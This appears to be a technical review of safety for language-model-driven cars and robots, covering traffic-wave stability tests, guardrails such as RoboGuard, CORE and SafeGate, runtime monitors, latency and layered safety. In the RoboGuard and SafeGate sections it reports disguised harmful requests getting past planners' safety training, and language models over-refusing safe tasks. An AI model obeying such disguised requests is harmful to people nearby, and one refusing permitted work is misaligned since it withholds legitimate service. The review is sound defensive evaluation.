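FollowerStopper is a controller designed to damp waves without every car having to use it. *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road* (McClain and Bhadani, 2025) simulated ten cars on a 100 m ring. The cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model with typical settings for human drivers. For these cars, A² / 2 + A × B is about 0.10, which is less than C (0.15), so the line is unstable by the string-stability condition used for the 22-car ring. The simulation is therefore a harder test than Qi and Guan's study, where the conventional cars were very stable.

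All ten cars started at about 5 m/s, with random differences of around 1 mm/s. These differences grew into stop-and-go waves in which cars often stopped completely. When the drivers reacted 0.5 s late, the waves appeared sooner and the smallest gaps shrank to less than 20 cm.

McClain and Bhadani then gave one car the FollowerStopper controller, with a desired speed of 4.75 m/s. It compares the gap with three boundaries, which move outwards as the car closes in on its leader faster. For example, if the car is closing at 1 m/s on a leader travelling at 3.75 m/s, the rule gives these commands:

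| Gap (m) | Commanded speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 5.5 or more | 4.75 (the desired speed) |
| 4.6 | 4.25 |
| 3.7 | 3.75 (the leader's speed) |
| 3.2 | 1.75 |
| 2.75 or less | 0 |

The car holds a steady speed slightly below that of the original traffic, so a longer gap opens in front of it. When the car ahead slows down briefly, the gap shrinks and the controlled car often does not need to brake, so the cars behind it do not have to slow down either.

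This one car removed the waves, both with and without delayed drivers. McClain and Bhadani confirm this with the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast small differences grow. A positive value means that they grow and a negative one that they die out:

| Traffic | Ten conventional cars | Nine conventional cars and one FollowerStopper |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.078 | −0.074 |
| 0.5 s delay | 2.857 | −0.066 |

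The signs of the exponents are more trustworthy than their sizes. If the exponents are per second, a value of 2.857 means differences grow 17-fold every second, which seems far too fast for cars that accelerate at no more than 0.73 m/s².

We don't know whether the same controller would calm traffic driven by language models. The nine other cars followed one fixed formula, and nothing disturbed them after the start, whereas the agents on the 22-car ring made new and inconsistent choices every half-second. The controlled car also had no delay. The ten gaps add up to the full 100 m, so the simulated cars seem to have no length, and ten real cars on the same ring would be much more tightly packed. A good next experiment would be to put FollowerStopper in one of the 22 cars on Qi and Guan's ring, then in two or three.

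### A pass-or-fail test for wave growth

An assessor can test for collective stability directly, with the language models, controllers and filters all running:

1. Line up the vehicles behind a lead car, at the highest speed and shortest gaps planned for real use, and let the traffic settle.
2. Have the lead car slow down by 1 m/s for a few seconds and then recover. Repeat this with shorter and longer slowdowns, because growth depends on the period of the wave.
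3. For each vehicle, record the largest departure from its settled speed.
4. Divide the last vehicle's figure by the lead car's. The line fails if the ratio is 1 or more.
5. Compare each vehicle with the one directly ahead of it.
6. Run the fleet again with no slowdown by the lead car, to see whether the agents start waves on their own.

Step 4 uses the same ratio that Abassi and colleagues use for their simulated lines of cars. *Adaptive Estimation-Based Safety-Critical Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (2023) describes the ratio the other way round, with the front vehicle's disturbance on top, but still treats values below 1 as stable. Taken literally, that test would pass a line in which slowdowns grow. In Gunter and colleagues' road test, a slowdown of 6 mph grew to 25 mph, so the correct ratio is 25/6, or about 4.2, which clearly fails.

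The lead car's first slowdown should be small because the cars behind it can only slow to a stop. If the lead car drops from 8 m/s to 1 m/s and every follower stops, the followers' drop in speed is only 1.14 times the lead car's, however unstable the line is.

Step 5 can detect a problem that the overall ratio misses. Suppose one agent triples a slowdown and the two conventional cars behind it each pass on 53% of the slowdown they receive. The overall ratio is 3 × 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.84, so the line passes that test, even though the car just behind the agent faced a slowdown three times as large as the original. Trakas and colleagues provide a suitable limit for each vehicle. Its speed must stay within the range of the vehicle ahead's speeds so far, plus or minus a fixed allowance. If the car ahead has varied between 7.3 and 8.3 m/s and the allowance is 0.2 m/s, the follower must stay between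 7.1 and 8.5 m/s. Over 22 cars, the allowances can add up to 4.4 m/s, so this check cannot replace the overall ratio.

A speed variation of 1 m/s may be a workable threshold for step 6. In the ring study's 11 runs with five agents, speed variation was 0.18 to 0.82 m/s when traffic flowed freely and 1.33 to 2.65 m/s when it jammed. The right value may differ for another road or fleet.

The whole test needs to be repeated many times because chance affects whether a wave forms, as on the ring road. If a fleet passes 59 independent runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%.

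## Turning rules about meaning into enforceable constraints

A robot can pass every test of distance, braking and wave growth and still hand a knife to a toddler. One objection to much of the work on robot safety is therefore that it addresses the wrong layer. On this view, engineers already know how to stop a robot from bumping into people, and that problem has little to do with the model in charge. The new problem, it holds, is that a model now decides what the robot should do, and almost nothing checks those decisions.

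According to this argument, the usual protections for software also don't carry over to physical actions. A programmer can try an action on an exact copy of a system, hold it for approval or undo it afterwards, but a simulated kitchen is only an estimate of the real one, and nobody can undo a burn. Harm can also depend on facts that no sensor measures. For example, breaking someone's ribs with the same force is harmful in a fight but may be unavoidable during CPR.

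The objection overstates how well filters prevent collisions. With Kim's barrier filter, a simulated robot still hit moving obstacles in about one run in ten. But the objection is right about the knife, since a filter that uses only distances has no basis for intervening. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that a robot needs separate gates on decisions and motion, since neither can replace the other. Their position paper bases this argument on gaps in existing methods and does not test the combination.

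A program can check some rules about meaning once someone has translated them into constraints, which is the best reply to the objection. For example, "Be careful near wet floors" can become an area of floor to avoid. The rule in the case of the broken ribs can't be translated this way because it depends on the person's purpose. A robot could ask about the purpose, but it would then have to trust the answer. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond alignment* that people can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions.

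### RoboGuard: rules about actions

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, uses one language model to write the rules and another to plan:

1. Before use, an engineer supplies general rules, such as "do not harm others", and a list of the commands the robot accepts.
2. As the robot explores, it builds a written map of regions, objects and the connections between them.
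3. GPT-4o reads the rules and the map, reasons through each rule in writing and produces temporal logic formulas. If someone is standing in region 1, a formula might be: always (not go to region 1).
4. A program translates the planner's actions into the same notation and checks them against the formulas.
5. If the plan satisfies every formula, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the program discards the plan and keeps only the safety formulas.

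The model in step 3 does not receive the user's request, so a deceptive request cannot directly make it drop a rule. Ravichandran and colleagues describe step 5 as following the user's plan as closely as safety allows, but their published algorithm rejects the whole plan if it contains even one forbidden action.

They tested RoboGuard with seven kinds of harmful task, such as blocking an emergency exit, and 210 trials for each style of request. Some requests were plain, and others disguised the harm to get past the planner's safety training:

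| Request | Plans carried out without RoboGuard (%) | With RoboGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe task | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful, plainly worded | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Harmful, standard disguise | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| Harmful, disguise found by automated search | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| Harmful, search with full access to RoboGuard's workings | not tested | 5.2 |

On a real wheeled robot, all 35 requests disguised by automated search worked without RoboGuard and none worked with it, though zero in 35 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. RoboGuard refused none of the safe tasks. But there were only ten for each type of environment, and most were as easy as counting chairs, so they show little about how it handles borderline requests.

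Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the plan produced by step 5 always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. They attribute the remaining failures to step 3, where GPT-4o sometimes wrote the wrong formulas or missed one. In some trials, for example, it had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

Far fewer attacks succeeded when GPT-4o reasoned in writing before it wrote the formulas. In one set of environments, 4.3% succeeded with this reasoning and 12.8% without it. When the model's output was more random, the figures were 4.3% and 25.7%. Better reasoning makes the robot safer here because a program then enforces the conclusions.

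Another limit is that the formulas restrict the commands in a plan but not the robot's path. Suppose a rule forbids going to region 1. A plan to go to region 3 satisfies the rule, but the navigation software picks the shortest route, which may run through region 1. Unless that software also receives the rule, the robot can enter region 1 without breaking the formula.

### CORE: rules about space

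CORE avoids this problem by turning each rule into an area of floor. It comes from much the same team, and Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*. The robot starts without a map or a list of specific hazards:

1. A vision-language model, Gemma 3 27B, examines a camera image and writes rules with four spatial terms: on, near, around and between. For example, it might mark the area around a wet-floor sign or between traffic cones as unsafe.
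2. A second network finds the pixels that belong to each object, and a program enlarges or joins those areas as the rule requires.
3. Depth measurements place the pixels on a grid of 20 cm squares. A square counts as safe if at least half of its sightings were safe.
4. A barrier filter uses the distance to the edge of the safe area to limit the robot's velocity.

The team ran 30 trials with safe tasks and 30 with unsafe ones in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In the unsafe trials, an ordinary controller steered the robot towards a hazard, such as a forklift or a coned-off area:

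| System | Safe tasks allowed (of 30) | Unsafe tasks prevented (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 29 | 28 |
| Correct rules supplied by people | 30 | 29 |
| Rules written by a language model before the run | 28 | 5 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 | 0 |

Obstacle avoidance prevented none of the semantic hazards (last row), which supports the objection about the wrong layer. Writing the rules in advance helped little because the language model could not anticipate what the robot would meet. However, the test suits CORE well because the hazards fall into three categories (danger zones, barriers and unsuitable surfaces), and CORE's instructions explain how to handle each one.

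On a real four-legged robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot, CORE handled 13 of 15 unsafe tasks correctly and wrongly blocked 2 of 15 safe ones. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the failures in simulation and on the Spot to the model writing the wrong rule or the system putting a rule in the wrong place, not to the barrier filter. In one hospital trial, Gemma listed a bin and a table but missed a wet-floor sign that was visible in the image, so the system treated the floor around the sign as safe.

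A correct rule can still produce the wrong safety margin. To enforce a rule about the area "around" a hazard, CORE enlarges the hazard in the camera image with a 50-pixel filter, which adds about 25 pixels on each side. With the Spot's camera, 25 pixels correspond to 14 cm at a distance of 3 m and 32 cm at 7 m. The margin therefore depends on how far the robot was from the hazard when the camera captured it, not on how dangerous the hazard is.

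CORE also comes with a guarantee that at least 90% of journeys will avoid undetected unsafe areas. The calculation assumes that the robot approaches a hazard from 4 m away at 0.35 m/s and that Gemma takes about 3 s per image, which allows three looks. Gemma wrote correct rules for unsafe areas in 85% of test images, and Ravichandran and colleagues lower this to 75% to allow for sampling error. If each look is independent, the chance of missing the hazard in all three is 0.25³, or 1.6%. The full calculation also includes a penalty for late detection. However, Gemma's measured response time was 4.4 s, which allows only two full looks and raises the chance of missing the hazard to 6%.

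The weak assumption is that the model's errors are independent from one image to the next. If glare hides a sign in one image, it will probably hide the sign in the next one too. In the main text, Ravichandran and colleagues reserve a third of the permitted risk for scenes that the model consistently misreads, but in the appendix they set this reserve to zero. They acknowledge there that assuming independence is not conservative, and that without it the guarantee falls to 75%. The 28 successes in 30 trials don't settle whether the assumption is safe, because they are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%.

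### SafeGate: a contract for each task

RoboGuard and CORE do not ask the user for missing facts before they write a rule. SafeGate does, and it takes its rules from templates written by people. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, based its categories of hazard on international safety standards for machinery and personal care robots. A command such as "bring the hot coffee to my daughter" passes through six stages:

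1. A language model lists the hazards of the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. It also lists missing facts, such as the daughter's age.
2. The system matches each hazard to a template in the library.
3. A fixed set of rules decides what to do. It rejects the command if a severe hazard is unpreventable, and asks a person if a critical fact is missing or a hazard has no template. Otherwise, it usually accepts.
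4. For an accepted command, a program fills in the templates to produce a task safety contract.
5. A planner writes a plan, and a solver checks it against the contract before the robot moves.
6. A monitor checks the contract before and after each action, and halts the robot if anything breaks it.

A contract has three parts. Invariants must hold throughout the task, guards must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions stop the task. For the coffee, an invariant might require the cup to stay upright, a guard might require the recipient to be old enough before the robot lets go, and an abort condition might stop the task if a small child comes within reach.

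Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 written tasks. SELP, one of the systems they compared, is a planner that takes its constraints from the wording of the command:

| System | Safe tasks wrongly blocked (of 83) | Unsafe tasks accepted (of 100) | Ambiguous tasks on which it asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 6 | 0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 40 | 0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 73 | 0 | 71.7 |
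| SELP | 12 | 26 | cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 21 | 39 | cannot ask |

SafeGate blocks far fewer safe tasks than the plain language models do, but it handles ambiguous tasks poorly. It accepted or rejected most of them when it should have asked for clarification.

RoboGuard did much worse on this benchmark than in its own tests, where it stopped nearly all the harmful plans. Those tests used a mobile robot and rules chosen for that robot, whereas the benchmark also includes handling objects and assisting people. The difference may reflect the rules each system had more than how well it enforces them. Obi and colleagues wrote both SafeGate's templates and the benchmark, which probably helped SafeGate.

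They then ran 30 hazardous scenarios in a household simulator. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard accepted 28. None of the scenarios was safe, so a system that refused every command would also have scored perfectly. Because SafeGate blocked every task before it ran, its contracts never had to govern a simulated robot. The team tried the contracts on a real robot but reports only qualitative results, so the contracts have no measured failure rate.

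### From a sentence to a keep-out distance

Suppose a robot has to carry a hot pan past a child, under the general rule "do not harm people". A hypothetical design could turn that sentence into a speed limit like this:

| Step | Result | Does it depend on a model's judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the objects | A pan and a child | Yes |
| Decide whether the pan is hot | Hot | Yes, unless the robot has a temperature sensor |
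| Apply the general rule to the scene | Keep the hot pan away from the child | Yes |
| Write the rule in logic | always (carrying hot pan → distance to child > D) | Yes, unless it comes from a template |
| Set D | 1.2 m | No, if an engineer has fixed the margins |
| Locate the child and assume a top speed | 4 m away, up to 1 m/s | Yes |
| Calculate the robot's speed limit | 0.4 m/s towards the child | No |
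| Limit the command to the motors | At most 0.4 m/s towards the child | No |

The 1.2 m is the sum of 0.4 m from the robot's centre to the end of the pan, 0.6 m for the child's reach and 0.2 m for errors in measuring position. The speed limit comes from the same barrier condition as before, with k = 0.5 per second:

robot's approach speed ≤ 0.5 × (distance − 1.2) − child's speed

The limit reaches zero at 3.2 m, so the robot can't get past the child in a kitchen 3 m wide. If the model classifies the child as a baby who crawls at no more than 0.3 m/s, the limit reaches zero at 1.8 m and the robot may be able to pass. The robot's safety and usefulness therefore depend partly on a guess about the child's age.

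If the model fails to detect that the pan is hot, the rule never applies. The filter might then enforce an ordinary collision margin, such as 0.7 m between the robot's centre and the child. It would maintain that margin perfectly even with the handle well within the child's reach, and its log would contain no violations.

Even with a correct rule, the robot needs a safe response for when it is about to break that rule. SafeGate's monitor halts the robot, which could leave the pan beside the child. Backing away or putting the pan on a high counter would be better, but someone has to include that response in the contract.

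### How far the guarantee reaches

All three systems give the same kind of guarantee. If the rule is right and the robot has perceived the scene correctly, the program will enforce the rule, within the limits of its model of the robot. The chance of harm is then at most the chance that the rule is wrong or missing plus the chance that enforcement fails. If a language model writes the right rule in 95% of scenes, even a perfect filter leaves up to 5% of them unprotected.

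Missing rules are harder to find than wrong ones. Somebody complains when an overly strict rule blocks a task, but if a rule is missing, the robot carries on. SafeGate partly addresses this by asking a person about any hazard that has no template, but it can't ask about a hazard that its language model never listed.

An assessor can measure the two sources of failure separately by running each scene twice, once with rules written by people and once with rules written by the model. Failures in the first set come from perception or enforcement, and any extra failures in the second come mainly from the model's rules. In CORE's version of this comparison, the model's rules led to one extra failure in 30 unsafe trials and one in 30 safe trials. A larger test should include hazards that fit none of the system's categories or templates, and enough ordinary tasks to measure how often the robot refuses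 work it could do safely.

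## Monitoring the machines in operation and combining the layers

A missing rule or a misread scene may come to light only when the robot is at work, so something has to watch it there. A runtime monitor can raise an alarm or trigger a fallback, but what it can catch depends on what it reads:

| What the monitor reads | A fault it can catch | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reasoning | A plan to overtake into oncoming traffic | A sound sentence followed by a bad path |
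| The match between text and path | A path that carries on when the text calls for a stop | A path that follows the text but passes too close to someone |
| The physical state | A gap below the safe distance | A hot pan within a child's reach |
| The group's behaviour | A slowdown that grows along a line of cars | One car about to hit a kerb |

### Checking the path against the sentence

The tests of faithfulness compared text and motion after the event. Yu and colleagues turned that comparison into a monitor for Alpamayo 1.5:

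1. Alpamayo writes its sentence and plans a path.
2. A program looks up the nearby lanes on a detailed map and finds the route that the path follows most closely.
3. The program measures how far the path lies from the centre of that lane, at points 0.8 s apart, and adds the car's speed and acceleration.
4. A second model, the judge, compares these numbers with the sentence and gives a score from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear match).
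5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

Without the map, a judge can mistake an ordinary bend for a sideways manoeuvre. The table shows how several versions performed on the 100 pairs with reliable text. Jev is a model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. The two-second check raises an alarm if another road user is in the area the car could reach within 2 s, regardless of the sentence.

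| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms on matching pairs (of 74) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Alarms on safe paths (of 91) | Median time per check (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With lanes, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 | not measured |
| With lanes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 |
| With lanes, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 |
| With lanes, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 |
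| Without lanes, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 | not measured |
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 | 0.002 |
| Two-second check | not applicable | not applicable | 4 | 33 | not measured |

The best version flagged most of the unsafe paths, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones. Ordinary roads should cause fewer alarms than these varied scenes. But Alpamayo can be queried for a new plan ten times a second, and at that frequency even a hundredth of the false-alarm rate found here would mean a false alarm about every 50 s.

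The right threshold therefore depends on what an alarm does. If it triggers an emergency manoeuvre, the monitor could act only on a score of 1. Between 77% and 88% of its alarms would then be correct, depending on the judge, but it would catch only 27% to 42% of mismatches. If an alarm saves the plan for review, a threshold of 4 catches at least 88% of mismatches, although more than half of the alarms are false. Yu and colleagues also tried waiting for two alarms in a row. With the Qwen judge, this raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

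In one respect, these figures overstate how well the monitor would work on the road, because people had already removed the unreliable sentences, which were a third of the total. A car would need another monitor to filter them out. The judge also had no measurements of other road users, so it sometimes treated mild acceleration as a failure by the car to keep its distance. Because Yu and colleagues tested recorded plans, nobody knows whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

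### Following a hazard over time

Some dangers are easier to recognise from several images than from one. *GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) turns each camera image into simple statements, such as that a cyclist is approaching from the front. Fixed rules convert these statements into limits on the car's action, such as requiring it to slow down or stop for the cyclist. A statistical model then weighs the evidence from the previous four steps, so the system can take a hazard into account even if the current image shows little of it.

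When the driving model proposes an action that breaks a limit, GPT-4o puts the limit into words and adds it to the prompt, and the driving model answers again. On a benchmark of accident cases, the share of DriveLM's answers that GPT-4o judged would end in an accident fell from 64.1% to 35.6%. The share fell from 89.3% to 32.5% for a second driving model and from 53.9% to 43.1% for a third.

Replacing each forbidden action with a cautious one, such as stopping, cut DriveLM's accident rate further, to 28.7%. But it also lowered the model's task performance score from 42.4 to 38.2, whereas asking the model again raised the score to 52.2. Asking again gives less assurance of safety, because the model that made the mistake still makes the decision, and the method as described does not check its second answer.

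Zhang and colleagues also compared DriveLM with an experienced driver when a simulated pedestrian ran into the road. The driver collided in 7 of 20 trials, DriveLM in 13, and DriveLM with GuardAD in 8. The difference between 13 and 8 could easily be due to chance. The researchers only checked whether the models would have called for a stop in the last 2.5 s before the collision, so the models never controlled the car.

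In a home, a monitor may have to recognise danger from video of the robot's own movements. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 438 clips, some from a physics simulator and others from a video generator. For each clip, people marked when the dangerous movement became visible, when it became impossible to stop and when the harm occurred. An alarm counts as timely if it comes after the first moment and at least 0.2 s before the second.

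| Monitor | Too early (%) | In time (%) | Late, but before the harm (%) | Missed or after the harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9 | 13.9 | 19.0 | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9 | 14.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9 | 22.2 | 15.3 | 8.7 |
| HD-Guard | 24.9 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 32.2 |

Claude Opus 4.1 reported a hazard in 94% of clips, but most of its alarms came before any hazard was visible. Every clip contains a hazard, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would detect them all. The benchmark does not measure how often a monitor would interrupt safe work. The two commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

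Pu and colleagues designed their own monitor, HD-Guard, in which a small model labels each image green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot at once, and a yellow one sends the last few images to a larger model while the small model keeps labelling new images. The average delay was 3.10 s, long enough for an arm moving at 0.5 m/s to travel 1.55 m. Pu and colleagues argue that the monitor's tendency to react early helps offset this delay. That seems a poor substitute for speed, since it could also stop a robot that is operating safely.

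### How far a car travels before it stops

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the delays add up like this:

distance = speed × (model delay + monitor delay) + speed² / (2 × braking)

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, measured how long Alpamayo 1 took to produce one path on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer for AI work. It took about 4 seconds, including one to two seconds to write the reasoning at about ten tokens a second.

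At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with braking of 8 m/s², the sum comes to:

| What has to happen before the car brakes | Distance during model delay (m) | Distance during monitor delay (m) | Braking distance (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo plans, then Jev checks the plan | 55.6 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 69 |
| Alpamayo plans, then DeepSeek checks the plan | 55.6 | 52.1 | 12.1 | 120 |
| A program checks the distance directly, in 0.1 s | 0 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 13 |

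If the obstacle appears just after Alpamayo has received its images, the car may have to wait almost a whole extra cycle, which adds up to 56 m in the first two cases.

If the model starts each plan only when it has finished the last, the car also spends 1.6 s without a current plan. Each path covers the 6.4 s after the images are taken but arrives 4 s into that period, and the next path does not arrive until 8 s.

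A car's own computer might be faster, and some of the delay is avoidable. Alpamayo took 13.33 s to produce six candidate paths when it wrote separate reasoning for each. Jeon and colleagues cut this to 4.10 s by making the six paths share one piece of reasoning and removing some wasted computation. The average error of the best path rose only from 0.725 m to 0.743 m. They still consider 4 s impractical for real-time control, but acceptable for a model that works alongside a lighter one.

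### Planning early and checking late

A slow model can still be useful if it decides in advance and something faster can cancel the decision. Qiu and Schotten (2026), in *Steins; Gate Drive*, designed such a system for a simulated motorway:

1. A program lists the actions open to the car and predicts how each would turn out in normal traffic, if a nearby driver did something awkward, and if a hazard such as a blocked lane appeared.
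2. A language model chooses one of these futures.
3. The choice becomes a forecast with an expiry time and a fallback action. It also lists conditions that must remain true, such as a gap of at least 12 m ahead, and conditions that cancel it, such as a time to collision below 2 s.
4. Once a second, a program compares those conditions with the current traffic.
5. If the forecast is still valid, a second call to the language model decides how to apply it. If not, the program takes a fallback action and requests a new forecast.

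The language model has no say in step 4. However confident its reasoning was, a broken condition ends the forecast.

Qiu and Schotten measure the benefit with "effective lag", the time taken by the two model calls minus the length of the forecast. With GPT-5.4 mini, the lag was 3.07 s for a one-second forecast and −0.01 s for a four-second one. The calls took about 4 s in both cases, so the reduction came from the longer forecast rather than a faster model. The car's average speed also fell, from 73.4 km/h with one-second forecasts to 68.7 km/h with four-second ones and 50.0 km/h with twelve-second ones.

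None of these runs had a collision, but each setting had only ten runs of 20 steps, and several language models that drove without forecasts had no collisions either. The traffic was too easy to show whether the live check prevents crashes, and Qiu and Schotten do not claim a safety advantage. Checking once a second would be too slow for a real car, which covers 19 m in that time at 68.7 km/h.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

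An alarm helps only if the machine has something safer to do. In a car, a simple controller that keeps to the lane and brakes could take over from the language model. The handover has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the car safe, so the monitor must raise the alarm before the car is in danger.

The car in the earlier example, travelling at 50 km/h, needs 12.1 m to brake. If the check comes 0.1 s late and the switch takes another 0.1 s, the car covers 2.8 m before braking starts. For it to stop 2.5 m from a stationary obstacle, the monitor must switch when the obstacle is still about 17 m away. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² of braking, it must switch at about 25 m.

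Returning control to the model needs a wider margin than taking it away. If the model regained control as soon as the obstacle was 18 m away, it might speed up, trigger the monitor and lose control again, and the repeated braking could spread to the cars behind as a wave.

The simple fallback controller also needs its own perception system, because if it relies on the same image network as the language model, both can miss the same pedestrian. Stopping is not always the safest outcome, as the stranded robotaxis in San Francisco showed. Bensalem and colleagues use the standard term "minimal risk condition" for the state a fallback should reach, and that state depends on where the machine is.

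### Three layers that rely on each other

In their position paper of May 2026, Bensalem and colleagues propose a way to combine the checks. Each of three layers has an assumption and a promise, and the promise of one layer is the assumption of the next:

| Layer | When it checks | Assumption | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot looks at the world | The person giving the order is authorised | The plan goes only to permitted places, includes every condition in the order and breaks no policy |
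| Operational | When sensor data are available, before movement | The user layer has kept its promise | The robot works only in conditions it was certified for, with less freedom as conditions get worse |
| Functional | Continuously during movement | The operational layer has kept its promise | No collisions, no excessive force, and a correction or safe stop if a limit is broken |

In the care-home example, the operational layer allows the robot into a dimly lit corridor but caps its speed. The functional layer can then rely on that cap. Information also travels upwards. If someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, the functional layer reports the problem, and the robot gets a new plan.

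Each check uses information that the earlier ones lack, which is a good reason not to rely on a single guardrail. But this does not show that every guarantee can be met, and "no collisions" is hard for a layer to guarantee around moving people. The paper gives illustrative probabilities but no measurements from a working robot.

### When failure rates multiply

People often defend layered safety by multiplying the layers' failure rates, which is correct only if the failures are independent and any one layer can prevent the harm by itself. Under those conditions, three layers that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together one time in a million.

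Bensalem and colleagues' layers form a chain in which every promise has to hold, so their formula multiplies the chances of success:

P(safe) = P(user layer holds) × P(operational layer holds, given the user layer) × P(functional layer holds, given both)

At 99% each, the system is safe 97% of the time. The difference between a chain and a set of backups is large, and shared failures affect them in opposite ways:

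| Three layers, each failing 1% of the time | Failures independent | Failures always together |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: harm if any layer fails | 2.97% | 1% |
| Backups: harm only if all layers fail | 0.0001% | 1% |

Bensalem and colleagues note that shared failures make their estimates pessimistic. They are correct about a chain, but for backups, shared failures make the usual estimate far too optimistic.

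In Yu and colleagues' results, for example, each of the four judges missed two of the nine unsafe paths with lane data. If the misses were independent, all four judges would miss an unsafe path only (2/9)⁴ = 0.24% of the time. But they all missed the same two, because in both cases the dangerous path matched its sentence, so four judges together found no more unsafe paths than one.

A distance check might have caught those two paths, since it tests for a different kind of fault. Bensalem and colleagues similarly suggest building the motion filter on a model of the robot's dynamics that shares nothing with the language model. They expect less benefit from using a different language model in each layer, because the models are trained on much of the same data and are all given the same plan.

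Whether two layers back each other up also depends on the hazard. A distance filter can slow a cart that the planner sends too fast towards a wall, but it does not protect against a planner that fails to account for a hot pan.

### What the single-machine argument leaves out

Even if every car on the 22-car ring had met the functional layer's guarantee, the traffic would still have jammed. Bensalem and colleagues restrict their argument to single agents. Their proposed extension would trace messages between agents back to an authorised person, but the cars on the ring exchanged no messages.

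A group needs its own contract. It could assume that traffic density and the share of cars driven by language models stay within a tested range, and guarantee that slowdowns shrink as they pass along the line, as measured by the wave-growth test. At the ring's highest density, four language-model cars out of 22 were sometimes enough to cause a jam, so the permitted share at that density would have to be below 18%.

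No single car can check this contract, because it cannot detect how many of the others use language models. A fleet operator or roadside system could monitor that share, the traffic density and the spread of speeds. When the spread grows, the operator or system could switch some cars to conventional controllers or lengthen the gaps. It would make these changes a few cars at a time, because if every car braked at once to open a longer gap, the braking could start a wave.

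The cars' own monitors add to the problem by causing needless stops. One an hour may be tolerable for a single car, but at that rate a group of 22 cars would have one every 2.7 minutes on average. If all the cars run the same model, their monitors may also raise alarms at the same time, for example when low sun affects every camera on the road.

### Layered products and the rules that apply to them

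Some companies already use a layered design. NVIDIA describes its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a learned system that does the main driving and a conventional safety stack that runs in parallel, adding redundancy and limits. The software assists a human driver, who is a further fallback. Google DeepMind described a similar division for robots when it launched its Gemini Robotics models in 2025, in which the model evaluates whether an action is safe in its context and can be connected to low-level safety controllers built for the particular machine. Neither company's description covers how often the limits on motion fail.

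The law focuses mainly on the component that performs the safety function. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". On that wording, a conventional filter would not seem to need this assessment merely because a language model chooses the robot's tasks. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires a car to fall back on a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. Under both regulations, approval covers a type of machine or vehicle, so it does not establish how a group of them will behave.
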